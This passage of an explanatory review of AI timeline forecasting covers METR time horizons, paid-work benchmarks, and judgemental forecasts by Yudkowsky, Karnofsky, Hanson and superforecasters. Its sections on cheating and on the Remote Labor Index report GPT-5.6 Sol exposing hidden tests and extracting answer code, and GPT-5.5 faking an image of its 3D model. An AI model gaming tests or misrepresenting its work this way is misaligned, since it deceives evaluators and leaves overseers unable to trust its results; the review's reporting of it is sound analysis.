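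One commenter objected that it matters what a person does with the month. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take that long, but the commenter expected language models to manage the first soon and the second never. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but thought the gaps would be shorter than people would otherwise expect. His scale is useful only if he is right, because otherwise a task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

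Ngo also listed things that neural networks would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025. Some of these predictions came true, such as coding agents being able to build and publish a simple app from a description. He expected at least one new theorem, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs, found a record arrangement of spheres in 11 dimensions, which probably counts. He was wrong about coherent five-minute films, since the leading video generators still mostly produced clips lasting seconds. Other predictions have no agreed test. For example, he thought that, averaged across all of McKinsey's clients, AI would write better business plans than any one person could, but nobody seems to have run that comparison.

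Two more predictions were about task length. Ngo expected AI to beat any human on any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes, but expected the best people to remain better at pursuing a plan over several days. Checking these predictions requires timing people and machines on the same tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, built a narrower, measurable version of Ngo's scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR measures it in four steps.

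1. Collect tasks that a program can mark. The original suite had 170, from picking out a shell script among four files (3 seconds) to making a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster (8 hours). The current suite has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Time skilled people on them. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if two people take one hour and four hours, the length is two hours.
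3. Run the model on each task, usually six to eight times, and mark every attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length, and read off the length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

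Take an imaginary model with these results:

| Task length for a skilled person | Successes in 10 attempts (invented data) | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9 | 88% |
| 15 minutes | 7 | 73% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 27% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 12% |

The best fit is $h = 1$ hour and $\beta \approx 0.73$. The curve crosses 80% at $60 \times (1/4)^{1/0.73} \approx 9$ minutes, which is the model's 80% horizon.

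If the model had passed four of the ten 16-hour attempts instead of one, its 50% horizon would nearly double, to 1.9 hours. But its 80% horizon would fall to about 5 minutes, even though the model did no worse on any task. The extra successes flatten the fitted curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

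### From four minutes to seventeen hours

The first four rows of the next table come from estimates that METR (2026) published in January. The rest come from METR's data file, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 h (0.5–1.8 h) | |
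| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4 h) | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0 h) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 70 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 3.1 h |

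In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting program that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. Opus 4.5's horizon, for example, fell from 5.3 hours to 4.9. The figures in the first four rows of the table predate the correction.

These results mostly support Ngo on long plans. At the end of 2025 the leading model's horizon was about six hours, well short of several days. His ten-minute prediction was wrong if "any task" is taken literally, because Opus 4.6, released after his deadline, still failed some of METR's tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes.

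METR has not added a model to its chart since Mythos Preview in May 2026, so the chart is missing every leading model released since then. METR tested one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not get a usable measurement.

### Where the measurement breaks down

A forecaster who sets the threshold in hours must also choose a success rate, which greatly affects the result. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Two models in the table have passed eight hours at 50%, and none has at 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon is about half as long as Opus 4.6's, but its 80% horizon is longer. Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability, but METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

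*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often on longer tasks, which is that they have a constant chance of failing in each minute of work. The probability of success would then be $p = 0.5^{t/h}$, where $t$ is the task's length and $h$ is the 50% horizon, and the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. In the table, it is four to ten times as long. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. A model can have a 50% success rate at a given length and still be consistent on every task, if it always passes half of them and always fails the rest.

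The suite also has few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR has timed people on just 5 and relies on estimates for the rest. According to METR, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take four hours or several days.

With so little data at the top of the range, a few tasks can change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks it has published, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12.0 hours to 7.2. Nearly all of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always completed. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks.

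The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. This is the reverse of the artefact in the invented example. METR tried about a dozen reasonable ways of fitting the data, and the resulting 50% horizons for this model differed by a factor of about 1.5.

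Cheating caused a bigger problem. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave away the answer. The horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
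|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as success | over 270 h | |

The usual rule seems sensible, since an employer wouldn't accept a stolen answer either, but it can understate what a model could do without cheating. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

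Each doubling of human time also doesn't add the same amount of difficulty for a machine, although METR's curve assumes it does. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's straight line did. Part of the early rise since GPT-4 thus reflects an easy stretch of the scale. Nobody knows whether there is another easy stretch, or a very hard one, beyond 30 hours.

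In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee doubts that new tasks can solve this, because METR may struggle to build software tasks long enough to measure the models of late 2026. The employee guesses that those models' true time horizon will exceed 100 hours.

### Alternatives to a pass mark

METR's method also loses information because it records every result as a pass or a fail. In July 2026, METR set out several alternatives based on two curves, which show the scores a model and a person reach at each level of spending. Models usually score higher than people on small budgets and lower on large ones.

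Suppose an engineer can make a program one percentage point faster for every $100 of paid time. A model gains 20 points for its first $100 and another 10 each time its budget grows tenfold. With these invented figures, the costs are:

| Gain in speed | Engineer's cost | Model's cost | Engineer's cost divided by model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | $2,000 | $100 | 20 |
| 30 points | $3,000 | $1,000 | 3 |
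| 40 points | $4,000 | $10,000 | 0.4 |

With a budget of $1,000, the model does as much work as $3,000 of human engineering. METR calls this kind of human equivalent a *continuous* time horizon, though here it is measured in dollars instead of hours. The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which the model still matches a person with the same budget, here about $3,550. The last column gives the *human-relative cost*.

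Forecasters can still use the cost ratio once a model beats people at every budget, whereas the expenditure horizon then has no finite value. But the ratio must be calculated at a fixed score, and the example shows that it depends heavily on which score the forecaster picks.

All of these measures depend on how many tokens the tester lets the model use. METR quotes the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, as saying that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. A threshold in human hours therefore has to include a token limit for the model.

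### Tests of paid work

Two newer benchmarks use work that people do for money. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare a model's work with an expert's, without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December.

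Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) describes a much harder test, made up of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, including 3D models, building plans, videos, music and web apps. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean was 28.9 hours and about $630. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Three trained evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

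When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%. With only 240 projects, chance alone could move Fable 5's rate four or five points either way.

Some of the gain came from changes in how the agents were run. At launch, each agent could spend $30 per project. The later tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours of running time. They also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5's lead over the models of 2025 therefore overstates how much the models themselves improved, and nobody has published its score under the original conditions.

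### Why the scores disagree

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 could complete software tasks that take people about six hours half the time, and it matched or beat professionals in 71% of GDPval's comparisons. But it produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of RLI projects. The model probably ran with somewhat different settings across the tests, but that can't explain such a large gap.

Much of the gap between GDPval and RLI results comes from the kind of work they test. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a language model can do by writing text or code. Many RLI projects require the agent to operate design or video software and notice what looks wrong. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of failed projects and missing or incomplete work in 36%. GPT-5.5 once used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of its 3D model of a bathroom, when the actual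 model was a crude, misshapen block.

The scoring also differs, since a program marks each METR task, while a human evaluator has to be satisfied with the whole of an RLI project. When the RLI's designers tried using an AI judge instead, it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could still help track progress, but it could not show whether a system had passed a threshold.

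The tests also show AI improving at different rates. METR's 50% horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the RLI count rose from 9 projects to 10. The RLI rate then almost quadrupled between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, but METR has no reliable horizon for that period beyond Mythos Preview.

The RLI also provides evidence on Ngo's central assumption. The Center for AI Safety compared success rates with how long each project took the freelancer and found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or testing a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a similarly weak relationship for video-understanding tasks. Human time predicts difficulty well in software but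 poorly across the wider range of paid work, so the RLI can't yield a time horizon even though it records human times.

### From tasks to jobs

Success on METR's tasks probably carries over well to self-contained programming with clear tests. Even there, the horizon reflects how long the work would take a newcomer to the code. METR tried models on a small set of real fixes to its own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held across the whole suite, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who already knew the code.

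Most jobs are also messier than the tests. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

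The paid-work benchmarks come closer to measuring a whole job, but they also leave out much of it. The RLI excludes projects that involve talking to the client, so the AI starts with a finished brief. For a freelance designer, finding out what the client wants may be half the work. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who reviewed both benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to imply that AI can do a whole profession.

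Reliability also matters more in a job, because tasks build on one another. If a day's work consists of eight tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of success, all eight succeed on only 17% of days. The real figure may be higher, because a worker who notices mistakes can fix them, but METR's tests provide little evidence about whether a model would notice its mistakes when no program is checking its answers.

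There is some evidence that progress extends beyond software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. They found that AI improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But they included only tasks that a language model could do with text, so their finding applies to parts of many jobs but few entire jobs.

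The most specific threshold proposed on METR's scale is one month of work, or about 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month, and a model that could do month-long tasks might learn how a company works, as they do. It would certainly have to learn a lot about its own project, but METR designs its tasks so that an outsider can complete them from the instructions. A model could therefore reach 167 hours on these tasks without having to find out what a colleague or customer wanted.

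## The case for informed judgement without a fixed metric

People who use an AI system every day learn things that tests don't record, such as whether it asks sensible questions when instructions are unclear and whether a colleague would catch its mistakes. Some forecasters think this knowledge is a better basis for predicting when human-level AI will arrive than a compute estimate or a test score. They make judgemental forecasts, which rest on a person's overall sense of progress rather than a fixed metric or explicit model.

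Informed judgement has sometimes anticipated progress well before measurements showed it. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, invited readers to refute his belief that Open Philanthropy had held bad views about when AI would arrive. One reader replied with a 2016 essay by Karnofsky, written four years before GPT-3. Karnofsky had relied on conversations with friends in the field, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He warned that they were junior researchers and not a representative sample, but he took seriously the possibility that a few broadly applicable methods would bring rapid progress on a very wide range of intellectual tasks. This fairly describes what large language models later did. The reader chose the passage with hindsight, so it shows only that such judgement can be good.

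Yudkowsky's reason for expecting AI before 2050 didn't need a metric either. As *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reconstructs it, either deep learning would work sooner than Cotra thought, or the many people looking for a better method would find one first. In both cases, AI would arrive earlier than she predicted. So far the first possibility seems to be coming true.

A bad metric can also be worse than none. Sixteen years after Deep Blue's win at chess, telling dogs from cats in photographs was still hard enough for computers to be the subject of a public competition. A forecaster who measured progress by chess would have thought human-level AI was close. Someone with no metric who noticed how little else Deep Blue could do would not have made that mistake.

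An invented example shows how much a misleading metric can cost. One forecaster has no idea when AI will arrive within the next 50 years and gives each year a 2% chance. Another trusts a metric that points to a particular decade, so she puts 90% on that decade (9% a year) and spreads the other 10% over the remaining 40 years (0.25% a year). If AI arrives in her decade, she gave the correct year 4.5 times as much probability as the first forecaster did. If it arrives in any other year, she gave it an eighth as much. Under the logarithmic score, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, she does better on average only if her decade has at least a

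$$\frac{\ln 8}{\ln 8 + \ln 4.5} \approx 58\%$$

chance of being the right one. Her real mistake is overconfidence, though, and she could keep the metric and trust it less.

### Extrapolating from impressiveness

The most natural judgemental method is what Cotra's 2020 report calls *subjective impressiveness extrapolation*. The forecaster judges how impressive the best AI systems have been over the years, decides how impressive a transformative system would have to be, and extends the trend until it reaches that level. Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* reproduces her hypothetical chart of this, in which impressiveness, plotted on an axis with no unit, rises until it crosses a threshold for transformative AI.

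Karnofsky says the method would work well if AI were "polite" enough to develop like a schoolchild. It would pass a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, then earn a doctorate, and finally do Nobel-worthy research. Forecasters could see the last stage coming decades ahead. But AI might first match the hardest thinking insects can do, then that of mice, monkeys, and finally people. In that case, it might not match even a fourth-grader until just before it could do science.

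He adds that even a child's progress would confuse someone who had never seen one grow up. After watching a child from birth to the age of eight, they wouldn't know that the child was about a third of the way to being able to start a business.

Karnofsky also considered a third path, in which AI can first do anything that takes a person one second, then anything that takes ten seconds, and so on. He thought this progression could be confusing too. He was probably too pessimistic, because METR has since measured something close to it for software, and progress has been regular enough to plot.

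Experts also disagree about how impressive the same AI systems are. Karnofsky quotes Cotra's description of the two camps in 2020. Researchers who expected transformative AI soon said that machines could already see about as well as people, understand written information and win at almost any strategy game. Those who expected it much later said that machines needed far more data than people, couldn't transfer what they learned to a slightly different setting, and showed little structured reasoning. Each view had been argued by at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

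Suppose one researcher thinks that AI is 60% of the way to the threshold and gains 10 points a year, while another thinks it is 20% of the way and gains 2. The first expects AI to reach the threshold in 4 years and the second in 40, and no measurement could settle who is right, because each is using a private scale.

Karnofsky prefers to extrapolate from underlying quantities such as the size and cost of AI models. He compares this to watching the temperature of water that has gone from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The water shows no sign of bubbling, but anyone who knows that it boils at 212 can predict that it will. Similarly, in January 2020 few people had a sense of a global emergency, but some looked at the exponential growth in COVID-19 cases and foresaw one. Both are good examples of impressions lagging behind a trend, but in both the forecaster knew roughly what would happen at a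 given value of the quantity. Nobody knows what model size or cost would produce human-level AI.

### Asking experts how far they have come

The economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers about past progress in their own subfields, which he reasoned they know much better than the future of AI as a whole. When he met someone with about 20 years' experience, he asked how much of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered in that time. The usual answer was 5% to 10%, and most of the researchers had noticed no acceleration.

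If a subfield covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in $T$ years and continues at the same pace, the time left is

$$T \times \frac{1-f}{f}$$

If 20 years of work covered 10% of the distance to human-level AI, the rest would take $20 \times 0.9/0.1 = 180$ years at the same rate. If it covered 5%, the rest would take 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably two to four centuries away at the existing rate.

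The result depends heavily on assuming a constant pace. If the pace instead doubles every 20 years, a subfield that has covered 10% covers another 20% in the next 20 years and 40% in the 20 years after that, reaching 70%. It covers the remaining 30% in another seven and a half years, for a total of about 48 years rather than 180. Starting from 5%, the total is about 66 years rather than 380.

| Distance covered in the past 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Years left if the pace doubles every 20 years |
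|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 66 |
| 10% | 180 | 48 |

Hanson's question is more disciplined than asking for a general impression, because the expert estimates a specific quantity and the date is calculated from that estimate. But the expert still has to judge how far away human level is, which is the hard part. The method also treats each subfield as if it advanced independently. Deep learning improved vision, speech and translation within a few years of each other, and a specialist in the translation methods of 1992 to 2012 had little reason to expect this.

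Hanson's view still appears in reviews of the subject. *Timelines to Transformative AI* includes it to show the range of opinion, and its author explained in a comment that it should count for less than an expert survey or a quantitative model. Giving it less weight seems right, but mainly because the constant-pace assumption has done so badly. The surveys also have serious problems.

### Why Yudkowsky avoids naming dates

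Yudkowsky relies on judgement but mostly declines to turn it into a date. In his 2021 critique of biological anchors, he called naming particular years a cognitively harmful activity. He feared that any probabilities he gave would be stupider than his intuitions, and that dwelling on dates was bad for people's mental health. He conceded that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

He put the point more bluntly in the discussion of his 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where he wrote that saying "I don't know" is better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff". He compared the habit of swapping dates for AGI to swapping astrological signs. But he accepted that someone who rejects another person's estimate can fairly be asked whether it is too early or too late, and he said Cotra's dates were too late.

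Yudkowsky also worries about credibility. In 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. He thought the title would make the group, and more cooperative people, lose credibility once 2027 came. Members of the group replied that they had offered a plausible scenario, not a confident prediction, and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Another commenter disagreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that someone who really believes AI is a few years away should say so loudly, partly so that they can stand corrected if it doesn't happen.

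Yudkowsky has sometimes given dates. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, although *Biological Anchors* describes the bet as not totally serious. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that parents conceiving a child then might "have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten. A commenter calculated that the child would start kindergarten in September 2028 and generously interpreted the remark as a median of late 2028.

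The same commenter guessed that Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 for transformative AI would have implied about 2056 for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone. If such an AI arrives after 2042, the midpoint between 2056 and the 2028 median implied by Yudkowsky's tweet, Cotra's median will have been closer. The drawback of Yudkowsky's approach is that his remark was too vague to hold him to, and other people had to guess at his forecast before they could compare it with anything.

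### Intuition against a poor model

The dispute over biological anchors became a more general one about whether a poor explicit model is better than intuition. One commenter defended Cotra's method as the "worst form of timelines prediction except all the other approaches". The commenter agreed that the argument was kind of crazy in some absolute sense and had little written support, but still thought it was better than guessing by intuition how close AGI is and how fast we are approaching it.

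A critic answered that being the clearest model available doesn't make a model likely to be true. Before they consider any model, most people have a vague mixture of guesses and analogies, and adding one detailed but improbable hypothesis hardly changes the mixture. The critic's point is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a forecaster's vague guesses give a 30% chance of AGI by 2052, and the model gives 50%. If she thinks the model has a 5% chance of being a good framework, her combined estimate is

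$$0.05 \times 50\% + 0.95 \times 30\% = 31\%$$

At a 40% chance, it would be 38%. The defender replied that biological anchors had a "medium" chance of being a good framework, so the two mostly disagreed about how much to trust it rather than how to reason from a given level of trust.

The defender also listed ways to strengthen the argument. Unlike an intuition about how close AGI feels, the argument has stated assumptions that people can check. A key one was that human designs lag behind natural ones by about the same amount in different fields. Researchers could compare more pairs of natural and artificial devices and repeat the comparison for 1950 or 2000 to see whether the lag behaves as the theory predicts.

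Another commenter, in a separate discussion, argued that impressive results alone are very weak evidence of how close AGI is. People who expect AGI soon and people who expect it decades later can both predict that AI will keep getting better at short tasks. Those who expect it later think AI might automate many jobs and speed up research without learning long-term planning, because current methods would need far too much data to learn it. Only a result that the two sides predict differently can help decide between them. The commenter suggested looking for unexpectedly efficient generalisation from short tasks to long ones, but admitted that this is hard to judge because both sides expect some of it.

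METR's measurements now provide some evidence of this kind. The leading models went from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours in about three years, which favours the faster view. But developers have also trained models directly on longer tasks, so at least part of the gain took substantial training. An observer who was only impressed by the gain would miss this.

A third commenter thought that an intuitive model is a perfectly legitimate one. On this reading, Yudkowsky has a mental model of what mathematicians call an inhomogeneous Poisson process, in which an event has some chance of happening at each moment and the chance changes over time. If $\lambda(t)$ is the yearly rate at which working AGI systems appear, the probability of at least one within $T$ years is

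$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\right)$$

If human-level AI has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it has arrived reaches 50% after about 35 years. If the annual chance starts at 2% and doubles every five years, the probability reaches 50% in less than 13 years. The forecaster estimates this chance from a sense of how the field is going and needs no threshold.

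This commenter's own rate depended mostly on impressiveness, benchmark trends and a vague sense of how often breakthroughs and slumps occur, and only somewhat on biological anchors. The commenter thought that someone with no intuitive model would do well to adopt Cotra's distribution. Another participant wanted to give the anchors more weight. Learning how much computation a brain uses should greatly narrow the estimate of anyone who can't say whether AGI is one year or 10,000 years away.

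Judgement has some role in all three positions. The Poisson model shows that a person can have a coherent forecast without a metric, but a coherent forecast can still be badly wrong. Whether forecasts of this kind tend to be wrong has to be checked against their record.

### How experts and forecasters have done

The largest record of informed judgement comes from the surveys by Grace and colleagues. Averaging many opinions can produce accurate estimates. At a country fair in 1906, about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their median guess of 1,207 pounds was within 1% of the true 1,198. Averaging works when people's errors are mostly independent and cancel out. The fairgoers could also see the ox, whereas people forecasting human-level AI can't observe what they are trying to predict.

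AI researchers' answers have been much less consistent. Every survey round shows a gap between tasks and occupations, and Karnofsky points out a second contradiction in the first survey. Researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061, but a different group of respondents put the automation of AI research, which is one of those tasks, at about 2104. Karnofsky concluded that the respondents weren't thinking very hard about the questions. The survey roughly matched his own dates at the time, which included a 50% chance by 2060, but he didn't consider it very informative.

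The surveys' median date for machines that can do every task has since moved to 2047 and then to 2042, so researchers have been learning from events. Nobody can say yet whether the latest date is accurate.

Superforecasters did badly on some questions that now have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, they expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, they expected only $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the 2024 forecast was already wrong when the results came out. Cotra's spending projections, which predicted a billion-dollar run in 2025, held up much better.

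*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the tournament's median forecasts of AGI. For those forecasts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom would decide whether AGI had arrived.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only five AI experts answered, so their answers are weak evidence on their own, but they gave 2030 nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. We would expect this difference if the case for informed judgement is right and AGI comes early, but all three groups put most of their probability on later dates.

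The superforecasters also gave transformative AI only a 3.75% chance by 2070, although they had given AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050. These forecasts can be consistent because AGI might exist for decades without transforming the economy. But when analysts put the superforecasters' own estimates of spending, prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, the result was about a 35% chance by 2070. The superforecasters may have had good reasons for going so much lower, such as doubts about Cotra's compute requirements, but nobody would have seen the need for an explanation without the explicit model.

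Intuition did help on one question. Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, which it did that year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, had given it 8%. Yudkowsky said that superforecasters had put it at 1%, but a commenter checked the tournament report and found that they had given it at least 5%. Yudkowsky's forecast was the best of the three, but all of them thought the event unlikely, and one question can't show who has the better judgement.

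The participants disagreed about why the superforecasters had done so badly. Yudkowsky suspected that they or their organisers had sensed what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. He noted that when the foundation held a contest for critiques of its views on AI, the prizes went to people who argued for later dates and lower risk. A commenter found this implausible, because superforecasters who wanted to please the foundation would have moved towards its staff's earlier dates. The simpler explanation was that nearly everyone had underestimated the progress of the 2020s.

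Yudkowsky's worry about social pressure is reasonable even if he is wrong about this case. Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 where people close to the foundation took early dates seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that saying so publicly would draw others into building AI. Experts may therefore publish forecasts that differ from what they believe.

Forecasters who follow AI closely seem to have done better. A commenter thought that users of Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, beat the superforecasters on AI because many Metaculus users work in the field or worry about its risks. This supports the case for informed judgement, but the result could also arise if people who already expected rapid progress were more likely to join the site.

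The median Metaculus date for the "first general AI system" moved later even as new models came out, from 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in the site's July 2026 question list. The question requires robotics as well as language, so rapid progress in software doesn't necessarily make the date earlier. Forecasters may have been right to move it later, or they may have overreacted in 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel is more cautious than its median AGI date of 2050 suggests. That date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The institute has also found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This finding uses metrics to check the experts' judgement, but it doesn't settle whether their date for AGI is too late, because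 an expert who is wrong about next year's scores can still be right that AGI will be a long way off even when scores are high.

Cotra's forecasts combine a model with judgement. Her median for transformative AI moved from about 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022. She attributed the change partly to deep learning's continued progress without a major setback. But she was also forecasting a different event in 2022, because she was picturing a somewhat lower bar, a system that could automate AI research, and expected wider effects to follow. More recently she has said that a self-sufficient AI population, a more demanding target, is more likely than not within ten years.

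### Useful probabilities and visible mistakes

The record supports the claim that informed people can give probabilities that are useful for making decisions, especially when the alternative is to assume that nothing will happen. A foundation has reason to prepare for powerful AI whether it puts the chance of its arrival within 20 years at 10% or 20%. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* warns against treating the flaws in a forecast as a reason to assume that AI is far off, since uncertainty allows for earlier dates as well as later ones.

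A fixed metric can also show a forecaster when she was wrong, which is harder to do with judgement. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance by 2036. Suppose someone else gave it 40%. If it arrives by then, the second forecaster will have given the outcome about four times as much probability as Karnofsky did. If it doesn't, Karnofsky will have given the outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as the other forecaster, roughly 90% against 60%. Either result would be some evidence about who had the better judgement, but it would come after 15 years and wouldn't refute either forecaster.

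When a forecast is built from explicit quantities, people can find its errors sooner and learn more from them. Crox could trace most of the error in the compute models to algorithmic progress without waiting for human-level AI to arrive. If Cotra had based her 2050 forecast on an overall impression, she could still have revised it to 2040 in 2022, but nobody could have identified which part of her reasoning was wrong.

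People who forecast by judgement can get some of this benefit by committing to intermediate predictions. The superforecasters' estimate of the cost of a training run was a judgement, and it proved wrong within two years. Ngo's list of things neural networks would do by the end of 2025 could also be checked where his wording was precise enough. Such predictions need measurable outcomes, but no single outcome has to be the threshold for human-level AI.

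Forecasts based on judgement also need a defined target. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post says that Anthropic expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027. That date is close, but people who disagree about today's models will probably disagree about whether the prediction has come true. The same difficulty explains at least part of the surveys' gap between tasks and occupations. The 2022 tournament named Bostrom as judge, which guarantees an eventual answer, but forecasters have to predict what he will count as AGI as well as what AI will be able to do.

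## Can a system pass the test without general intelligence?

A named judge such as Bostrom still needs evidence, and much of it will come from tests. The main objection to any measurable threshold is that a system could pass the test without being generally intelligent. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A test contains a small sample of tasks.
2. Human-level AI is a claim about all the cognitive tasks that people can do.
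3. Success on the sample supports the wider claim only if systems that do well on the sample also tend to do well on the rest.
4. Developers can train a system for the sample, or for tasks like it, and this weakens the link.

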